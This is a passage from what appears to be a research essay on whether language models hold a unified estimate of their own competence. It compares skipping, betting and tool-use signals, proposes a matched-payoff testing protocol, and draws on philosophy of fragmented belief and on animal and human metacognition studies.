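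Gemini's low agreement score may therefore reflect its response policy. Suppose two models have equally good self-knowledge, and the estimates behind their two channels are normally distributed and correlate at 0.5. One model answers half the questions in each channel, and its choices to answer or decline correlate at 0.33 across channels. The other answers 97% in each channel, and its choices correlate at only about 0.17. With 200 questions, the second model declines six in each channel. Its measured correlation is −0.03 if the two sets of six share no questions, 0.14 if they share one and 0.31 if they share two, so a comparison of the two models would depend largely on luck.

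This explanation fits R1 less well, because the choices of a model that declines almost everything vary as little as those of a model that answers almost everything. R1 was probably less extreme in MIRROR, where it failed confidently on 38.7% of the parts from its weak subjects and so must have answered at least that many itself. Perhaps its choices there were varied enough to reveal agreement that Gemini's uniform choices would have hidden. We would need each model's answer rate in each channel to test this.

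The two benchmarks differ too much for a firm conclusion. R1 answered nearly every two-choice question correctly in the Battery but only 44% of MIRROR's free-answer questions, so doubt was warranted much more often in MIRROR. Skipping a question earns a stated reward in MIRROR, whereas withdrawing an answer in the Battery has no stated payoff. The comparison also covers only two models, which any two unrelated measures would rank in the same order half the time. Of the other models in the Battery, only Qwen 3 235B has a published agreement score in MIRROR, and the origin of that score is doubtful.

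*Nudgeability* (2026) gives more direct evidence that response policy can change without drawing much on self-knowledge. Its experiments stop a model partway through its reasoning, insert a sentence of confidence or doubt, and let it continue. Doubt made models use tools more, by over 60 percentage points in the most extreme cases. But whether a model changed its decision on a problem had little to do with its competence on that problem. In the median case, 42% of the changes were well targeted, only 2 percentage points more than if the problems had been chosen at random. The models' decisions without an inserted sentence did contain some information about their competence, so a researcher who saw only the rise in tool use could easily mistake it for better self-knowledge.

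### A protocol for comparing models

A fair comparison would start with the same questions for every model and channel. When Ghosh and colleagues compared calibration on whatever data each signal had, the average error was similar for stated confidence (0.036) and agreement among repeated answers (0.043), but on the 842 questions with complete data, the errors were 0.037 and 0.070.

The payoffs should also pose the same choice in each channel. In this example, every option except answering alone is worth 6 points.

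| Channel | Answering the question alone | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | 10 points if right, 0 if wrong | Skip for 6 points |
| Difficulty selection | 10 points if right, 0 if wrong | Answer an easy question for 6 points |
| Tool use | 10 points if right, 0 if wrong | Look up the answer for a fee of 4 points, leaving 6 |

All three channels offer a choice between a safe 6 points and a gamble for 10, so a model's attitude to risk should matter equally in each. A model that maximises points should answer alone when its chance of success is above 0.6. The 6 points are safe only if the model always gets the easy questions right and the lookup tool always returns the right answer. The tool also has to run, and its fee has to count towards the score, whereas Wang simulates the tools and charges nothing for them. Bets don't need a threshold if researchers use a scoring rule that rewards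 a bet in proportion to the model's chance of being right. Researchers can't match payoffs for free answers, because free answers have none.

A threshold of 0.6 won't suit every model. A strong model should answer nearly everything at that threshold, so its choices would reveal little. Researchers could use a separate set of questions to find, for each model, a safe payoff at which it answers between 30% and 70% of the time. They would then use that payoff across all of the model's channels.

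Many models respond weakly to payoffs, so researchers may need to adjust the prompt's wording too. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen 2.5 7B stood by almost all its answers under permissive prompts and abstained almost every time under strict ones. The researchers chose a prompt in between so that the model made both decisions often enough to study. Researchers should find such a prompt in a pilot and keep it unchanged throughout the main experiment. If no reasonable prompt makes a model do both often enough, they should report that its agreement can't be measured in that channel.

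#### Repeated runs and reasoning

Each question should appear several times in each channel, with different paraphrases of the instructions and a temperature above zero. Cacioli presented each question only once and listed repeated testing as future work. With six paraphrases, researchers could average the results for each question over two groups of three, then correlate the two sets of averages to estimate each channel's reliability. They could then tell whether weak agreement between channels comes from noise or from consistent differences in which questions each channel marks as hard.

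A test with 500 questions, five channels and six paraphrases needs 15,000 replies per model, about twice as many as a full run of MIRROR. Moran and Whiting spent about $4,000 on roughly 200,000 replies, or 2 cents each. At that price, the test would cost only about $300 per model, though long reasoning would raise the cost.

Where a developer allows it, researchers should test the same model with reasoning on and off, and record how often the model solves the question before choosing. In the Battery, DeepSeek V3.2 without extended reasoning kept 97.8% of its answers on one track, while R1 withdrew nearly all of its answers. This fits Cacioli's suggestion that long reasoning makes R1 cautious, but a reasoning version of Qwen 3 was among the models that kept almost all their answers. These comparisons are between different models, so they don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

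Reasoning can also change which data are missing. Blandfort and Pawar found that Claude Sonnet 5 answered one type of question with reasoning on but refused it with reasoning off. Researchers should count refusals, unreadable replies and failed connections separately for each model and channel. In MIRROR, the share of replies that the software couldn't read ranged from 0% to 16%. If such replies come mostly from hard questions, dropping them could change the agreement score.

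#### Analysis and hypotheses

The results should include all ten correlations between channels, before and after subtracting other models' signals. With 500 questions, a correlation near zero has a 95% interval of about ±0.09, so small differences between models will often be uncertain. Researchers can calculate intervals by repeatedly drawing random sets of questions, keeping all the replies to a question together. Using the same random sets for every model makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually hard set affects all of them.

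Before the main run, researchers should commit to their exclusion rules and to a specific prediction, such as a mean correlation above 0.10 after subtracting other models' signals. With ten correlations, several models and many possible exclusions, some interesting pattern will probably appear by chance. In Blandfort and Pawar's development data, for example, models' predictions fitted their own behaviour better than other models' mainly on two of the nine evaluations. On held-out data, the advantage on those two was −0.11 and 0.03.

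No researcher appears to have published a cross-channel agreement score for any model released since mid-2026. Blandfort and Pawar tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the newest models in their study, on predictions about their own behaviour, not on skips, bets or tool calls. These three models' self-reports were not measurably more accurate than those of smaller models, although the interval for the difference (−0.12 to 0.17) does not rule out a modest improvement. Several of the newer models also behaved almost identically across the conditions of the longer tasks, which left little to predict. Tests of skipping and tool use would have a similar problem unless the questions were hard enough for these models to get a good share of them wrong.

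## What low agreement would show about a unified self-model

Wang's agreement scores for eight models average 0.09, and it is tempting to conclude that most of these models have no single view of their own competence. The argument runs as follows:

1. If a model has a unified self-model, all its channels draw on one estimate of its competence.
2. Channels that draw on one estimate agree about which questions are hard.
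3. The model's channels don't agree.
4. Therefore the model has no unified self-model.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The first premise is true by our definition, though that definition is demanding. The second is false as stated, because one estimate leads to matching choices only if the channels also have similar thresholds and little noise. The third rests on one benchmark, and Wang didn't correct its scores for noise or differences in threshold.

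Low agreement could be evidence against a unified self-model without ruling one out. The real probabilities are unknown, but suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is equally likely to have a unified self-model or not. Suppose also that low agreement would appear in 90% of models without one and, because of noise and mismatched thresholds, in 60% of models with one. Observing low agreement would then lower the probability of a unified self-model from 50% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9), or 40%. If a better experiment reduced the 60% to 5%, the same observation would lower the probability to about 5%.

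### Three imagined systems

Three hypothetical systems face the same 200 questions, 100 that look hard to most models and 100 that look easy. On any question, a system may lack a fact it needs or reason unreliably, and either problem makes a wrong answer more likely. These problems have the same distribution for all three systems.

| | Both problems | Missing fact only | Shaky reasoning only | Neither |
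|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-looking questions | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Easy-looking questions | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |

Each system can skip questions in one channel and call a tool in another. We count both as declining to answer alone.

The first system combines the two problems into one estimate of its chance of success. Skipping earns little, so it skips only the 26 questions with both problems. Tool calls carry almost no penalty, so it answers without a tool only on the 20 questions where this estimate is highest. Four of these look hard and 16 look easy.

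The second system has two separate estimators. It skips the 60 questions where it lacks a fact and calls a tool on the 60 where its reasoning is unreliable. Both signals are accurate, but they track different sources of error.

The third system has no information about its own problems. It has only a rough estimate of how hard each question looks, which any other model might also have. In each channel, it declines 90 of the hard-looking questions and 10 of the easy-looking ones. Within each group, its choices in the two channels are unrelated.

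| | One estimate | Two estimators | Difficulty guess only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone in both channels | 20 | 106 | 82 |
| Declines only when it can skip | 0 | 34 | 18 |
| Declines only when it has a tool | 154 | 34 | 18 |
| Declines in both channels | 26 | 26 | 82 |
| φ, all questions | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| φ, hard-looking questions | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| φ, easy-looking questions | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

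Across all questions, agreement is lowest for the only system with a unified self-model and by far the highest for the system with no self-knowledge. The third system's choices even look well informed, because about 69% of the 100 questions it declines in each channel have at least one problem, compared with 47% of all questions.

Separating the hard-looking questions from the easy-looking ones removes the third system's agreement, but it also leaves the first system with correlations of only 0.12 and 0.04. With 100 questions in each group, correlations between unrelated choices would typically differ from zero by about 0.10 by chance, so we could not distinguish the first system from the second in a real experiment of this size.

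The direction of the disagreements is more informative, but it is still weak evidence when the answer rates are so different. The first system never skips a question that it would answer without a tool, while the second does so 34 times. Even if only question difficulty linked the first system's choices, its count would be zero about a quarter of the time.

Changing the payoffs so that skipping and tool calls had the same threshold would help much more. The first system would then decline exactly the same questions in both channels, so its φ would be 1 in each group, while the second system's φ would stay at zero.

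High agreement wouldn't establish a unified self-model either, even after removing the effect of shared difficulty. Suppose the second system's reasoning were shaky on exactly the questions where it lacked a fact. Its two estimators would then mark the same questions and φ would be 1, even though the estimators were unconnected. To distinguish such a system from one with a single estimate, a researcher would have to find questions where only one of the two problems occurs, or intervene on the model's internals.

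### Stored and freshly computed estimates

A model probably makes a new estimate of its competence each time it sees a question, rather than consulting the stored record that the word "self-model" suggests. Wang ran every channel in a fresh conversation, so the channels had only the question and the model's weights (the numbers set by training) in common. The weights could store a general fact such as "weak at spatial reasoning", but they are unlikely to store a separate entry for each of 5,000 new questions.

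A unified self-model would then be more like a single procedure that gives the same result in every channel than like a single record. Elga and Rayo (2019) discuss a similar issue for human minds in *Fragmentation and information access*. They argue that a person can have quick access to information without having represented it in advance. They borrow Rohit Parikh's analogy of a customer who only wants a book quickly and doesn't care whether the seller takes it from a warehouse or prints it on demand.

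By this standard, a freshly computed estimate predicts a model's choices as well as a stored one, provided every channel produces the same result. But a computed estimate, unlike a stored one, may change with the prompt. Kim and Kang found that changing the prompt before a fixed answer changed which answers had high token confidence. Two channels could therefore use the same procedure and still disagree because their prompts differ.

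Some evidence suggests that models can compute facts about themselves when asked. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict a property of an answer, such as its second character, without first writing the answer. Training GPT-4o on examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. They then trained other models on the same kind of examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour about 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's.

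Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may simulate its answer internally and use that to predict the property it is asked about, though they didn't test this mechanism. The models they tested are old by now, and the method failed on tasks with longer outputs, such as writing a story. Predicting an answer also differs from judging whether it is right.

Another of their experiments suggests a way to tell stored estimates from fresh ones. They trained a model to behave differently without showing it any predictions about the new behaviour, and its predictions shifted towards that behaviour. A stored description of the old behaviour would have been out of date. A similar test for competence would teach a model new facts without any examples of skipping or tool use. If the model stopped skipping questions about those facts but kept searching for the answers, its skips would reflect its current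 ability, while its searches would probably reflect an old habit.

Newer models still fail to anticipate simple changes in their own competence. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, describe a maths problem that both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved correctly. Adding a short misleading statement changed the answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials for GPT-5.5 and in all ten for Gemini. When asked in advance, both models said that the addition wouldn't change their answer. An accurate internal simulation would have revealed the change. (This is one example, which the researchers chose as an illustration.)

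Zeng and colleagues call a model good at self-modelling if its statements match its behaviour, whatever causes the match. Two of their nine tasks, predicting the chance of a correct answer and recalling an earlier confidence, concern competence directly. They score each model by how much it improves on a simple rule that ignores the individual question. The ranking of models changes from task to task, but this is a comparison across models rather than across questions.

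Zeng and colleagues also found that training on self-modelling tasks somewhat improved performance on tasks left out of the training. If training a model to skip well also improved its bets and tool calls, that would be a reason to think the channels share a source. But the models in their study might simply have learned more about how language models behave in general, and Zeng and colleagues don't treat the improvement as evidence of privileged access.

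### Estimates that some tasks cannot reach

By definition, the estimate in a unified self-model affects every channel. If we relax that requirement, a model could have a good estimate that affects only some of its choices.

Elga and Rayo give the example of Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks Jack how he knows her, he immediately says that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't come up with the name. It would be wrong to say simply that Jack has this information or that he lacks it. Elga and Rayo describe such a person with an *access table*, which lists the information available in each situation, or *elicitation condition*. Here is a hypothetical table for a language model:

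| Elicitation condition | Information that guides the choice |
|---|---|
| The model may skip the question | It often gets three-digit multiplication wrong |
| A calculator is available | It often gets three-digit multiplication wrong |
| The model picks a harder or an easier task | No relevant information |

A model could estimate its own competence accurately and still show low agreement between its signals if it chose tasks for their reward. It would skip 847 × 293 when allowed to, and use a calculator when it had one, but it might still choose that problem over an easier one with a smaller reward. Its task choices would then be unrelated to its errors and to its other signals.

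In another of their cases, a witness to a crime has contrary information in two situations. She confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups, but confidently describes a fat man without a beard to a police artist. If two channels of a model had contrary information in this way, questions that looked hard in one would look easy in the other, and the correlation would be negative. If one channel instead had no access to the estimate, its correlation with the other would be near zero. Only the separate correlations can distinguish these cases.

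An estimate that a channel can't reach is hard to distinguish from one that doesn't exist. Elga and Rayo's puzzle about whether any English word ends in "mt" suggests an approach. Most people know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but they need some time to find the answer. Once they do, information they already had becomes available for a new purpose.

A researcher could also ask a model to rate its confidence before it chooses between two tasks. If its choices then began to correlate with its errors, the model probably had the information but did not use it under the original prompt. If no prompt, probe or training revealed an estimate, it would be more reasonable to conclude that none existed. The researcher would have to check which choices changed, not only how many, because Zong and colleagues found that asking for a confidence score can change how often a model answers. The request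 might also cause the model to compute a new estimate instead of revealing an existing one, though this distinction matters less if models always compute estimates afresh.

Research on a different kind of self-knowledge shows that a model can carry information without using it in its reports. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found six open models whose activations distinguished their own messages from others', but the models could not report which messages were theirs.

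Reasoning may connect information that was available only for some purposes. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Rayo and Elga argue that rational agents must often go through trains of thought that make their states of mind more unified. This would fit the high agreement score of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, although R1 may instead solve each question from scratch every time.

Fragmentation may explain disagreement too easily, because a table with a separate row for every prompt would fit any behaviour. Elga and Rayo acknowledge the danger of merely listing specific dispositions and ask for conditions broad enough to give a systematic description. For a language model, a row such as "may skip the question" should therefore also predict what the model does with new wording and different payoffs. Moon found that one added line could sharply raise abstention, which suggests that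 such predictions will often fail for small models.

An access table also doesn't describe the mechanism behind the choices. Elga and Rayo stress that its rows need not correspond to parts of the mind, so even a successful table for a language model wouldn't show that the model has separate estimators. The philosopher Schwarz finds fragmentation models promising but still calls them "a crude simplification".

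### Disagreement in animals and people

Researchers who study animal metacognition have also had to ask whether several tests measure one ability. *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) lists four mechanisms that could make an animal decline hard tests or bet more after correct answers. The last column of the table extends this list to language models.

| Mechanism | Example in animals | Possible counterpart in a language model |
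|---|---|---|
| Cues in the environment | A dolphin declines tones in a range that has rarely earned it a reward | The model skips long questions |
| Cues from the animal's own behaviour | A monkey bets little after responding slowly | The model bets little after writing a hesitant answer |
| Competition between responses | An animal declines because it has no strong urge to respond | The model writes SKIP because no answer has a high probability |
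| Introspection | A monkey declines because its memory is weak | The model uses an internal estimate of its competence |

Different tests rule out different mechanisms. When a monkey bets after it has responded, the bet doesn't compete with the response, but the monkey can use its own slowness as a cue. When it must accept or decline a memory test before seeing the options, it can't use hesitation over them as a cue. Hampton's own experiment with macaques used this second design, and he tentatively considers introspection the most likely explanation for its results.

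The same reasoning applies to a language model's channels. A SKIP can result from competition between possible replies, but a bet placed after the answer can't compete with it. So skips and bets might disagree because they rely on different mechanisms, even if each helps predict the model's errors.

Hampton concludes that the studies consistently show animals regulating their choices adaptively, but that it is much less clear whether one mechanism is responsible. Some of the cues are public, meaning that an observer could use them equally well. In Hampton's example, a psychologist who is asked whether he can answer a six-year-old's question about psychology can say yes without searching his memory, and a friend could predict his success about as accurately. A language model that judges questions by how hard they look would also be using a public cue.

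In *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, Hampton (2019) says that monkeys use both public and private signals, and that the available information changes during a task. Monkeys' judgments improve their accuracy more when they can see the memory test than when they must decide before seeing it. The same monkey can therefore give different signals about the same memory just because the researcher asks at a different time. Hampton also notes that monkeys can transfer metacognitive skill to new kinds of task, "at least weakly".

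*Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* compares monkeys' performance on perception and memory tasks. Their daily accuracy on the two tasks correlated at 0.27. *Metacognitive efficiency* measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones after allowing for performance. Its correlation between the tasks was 0.11, which was not statistically significant. But with about 80 daily scores, the true correlation could be as high as 0.3.

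Metacognition looks more unified in larger samples of people. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) gave 181 people four tasks testing memory for word pairs, general knowledge, visual perception and mental manipulation of letters and numbers. After each answer, participants rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. Metacognitive efficiency correlated significantly in five of the six pairs of tasks. Most earlier studies had found no significant correlation, and the researchers suggest that those studies' samples of 23 to 52 people may have been too small. A weak correlation between two of a model's channels could likewise come from too few questions.

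Those four tasks covered different subjects but used the same confidence scale, whereas MIRROR keeps the questions the same and changes how the model expresses its confidence. Research on people's willingness to take risks is closer to MIRROR in this respect. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. Some were behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries, and others were questionnaires about attitudes or real habits such as smoking.

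| Type of measure | Average correlation with others of the same type | Correlation after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tasks | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Self-reported attitudes | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Reported habits | 0.18 | 0.65 |

The behavioural tasks correlated only weakly with one another, averaging 0.08, and with self-reported attitudes, averaging 0.06. Noise explains part of this, but dividing 0.08 by the average reliability of 0.46 to correct for it gives only about 0.17. Frey and colleagues corrected each pair separately, which raised the correlations, some of them greatly, but a clear gap remained between the behavioural tasks and the other measures.

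They nevertheless found a general factor of risk preference that was stable over six months (a correlation of 0.85). It accounted for much of the variation in several questionnaires about attitudes and habits, but for little or none in the behavioural tasks. A researcher who had used only the behavioural tasks might have concluded that people have no general attitude to risk. This counts against the second premise, because a stable trait can exist even when tasks designed to reveal it barely agree.

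The result also challenges the usual reason for preferring choices to self-reports. Frey and colleagues cite research on impulsivity in which other people's descriptions of a person correlated at about 0.5 with the person's self-reports, but at only about 0.1 with behavioural tasks. Language models' self-reports may deserve less trust than people's because training rewards plausible statements. Even so, a choice under artificial payoffs isn't necessarily a better measure.

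One explanation Frey and colleagues consider is that people form a preference on the spot, in response to each task's instructions and format. Similarly, a model might compute its estimate afresh for each prompt. *The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) also reports that people's measured preference for risk changes considerably with the method used to measure it.

The average of 0.08 for people's behavioural tasks isn't comparable to MIRROR's 0.09, although the figures are close. Frey and colleagues, like Mazancieux and colleagues, compared overall scores across people, and the monkey study compared them across days. Unlike Wang's index, none of these studies measures agreement about individual questions.

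Disagreement between tasks is common in creatures that we usually credit with a self. If disagreement alone ruled out a unified self-model, it would be hard to argue that people have one. Some philosophers and psychologists might accept that people don't. But we have other reasons to think that people have a fairly unified view of their abilities. For example, they can remember an earlier judgment and notice that it conflicts with a later one. A model that answers in separate conversations cannot do this. The comparison with people therefore weakens the case against a unified self-model in language models, but gives no positive reason to believe that they have one.

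### When disagreement would count against a unified self-model

Two channels may still disagree after a researcher matches the thresholds, repeats each question enough to remove most of the noise, and accounts for response policy and shared difficulty. The interpretation then depends on whether each channel predicts errors specific to the model.

| Agreement between two channels | Do they predict the model's own errors? | Most natural explanation |
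|---|---|---|
| High | Both do | One estimate, or two estimators that respond to the same problems |
| High | Neither does | A shared habit unrelated to competence |
| Low | Both do | Separate estimators |
| Low | Only one does | An estimate that the other channel can't reach |
| Low | Neither does | No usable estimate of the model's own competence |

In all three cases of low agreement, no single estimate guides both channels, so the model lacks a unified self-model in the sense used here. The original argument would then be sound for that model.

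Low agreement could still be consistent with a single hidden estimate that each channel distorts in its own way, but this hypothesis predicts nothing if a new distortion can be added to explain every disagreement. Thresholds and noise are reasonable explanations because researchers can calculate or measure them independently of the agreement score, whereas a distortion inferred only from the disagreement has no independent support.

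Persistent disagreement would also make it unclear what we mean by "the model believes it is bad at this". Elga and Rayo show the difficulty by adding a second witness, who picks clean-shaven men from line-ups but describes a bearded man to the police artist. We could say that either witness is confused about the beard, or that they believe both that the man had one and that he didn't. But we couldn't predict from either description which witness would pick which man. To do that, we have to say what each witness believes when viewing a line-up and when describing the man to an artist.

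Suppose a model reliably skips the spatial questions it would get wrong but never looks up their answers when it has a suitable tool. The statement "the model knows which spatial questions it can't answer" would predict when it skips but not when it uses the tool. A developer who had tested only skipping and relied on that statement would wrongly expect the model to look up the answers. An accurate statement would have to specify the channel, and the model would have no single belief about its ability.

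Elga and Rayo's account of belief is less strict. They think ascribing a belief to a fragmented person is appropriate if the access table predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with that belief. A model might well meet that standard if its skips, bets and task choices agreed but its tool calls followed a separate habit. It would have no unified self-model by our definition, but we could still predict most of its choices by saying that it "believes" a question is too hard.
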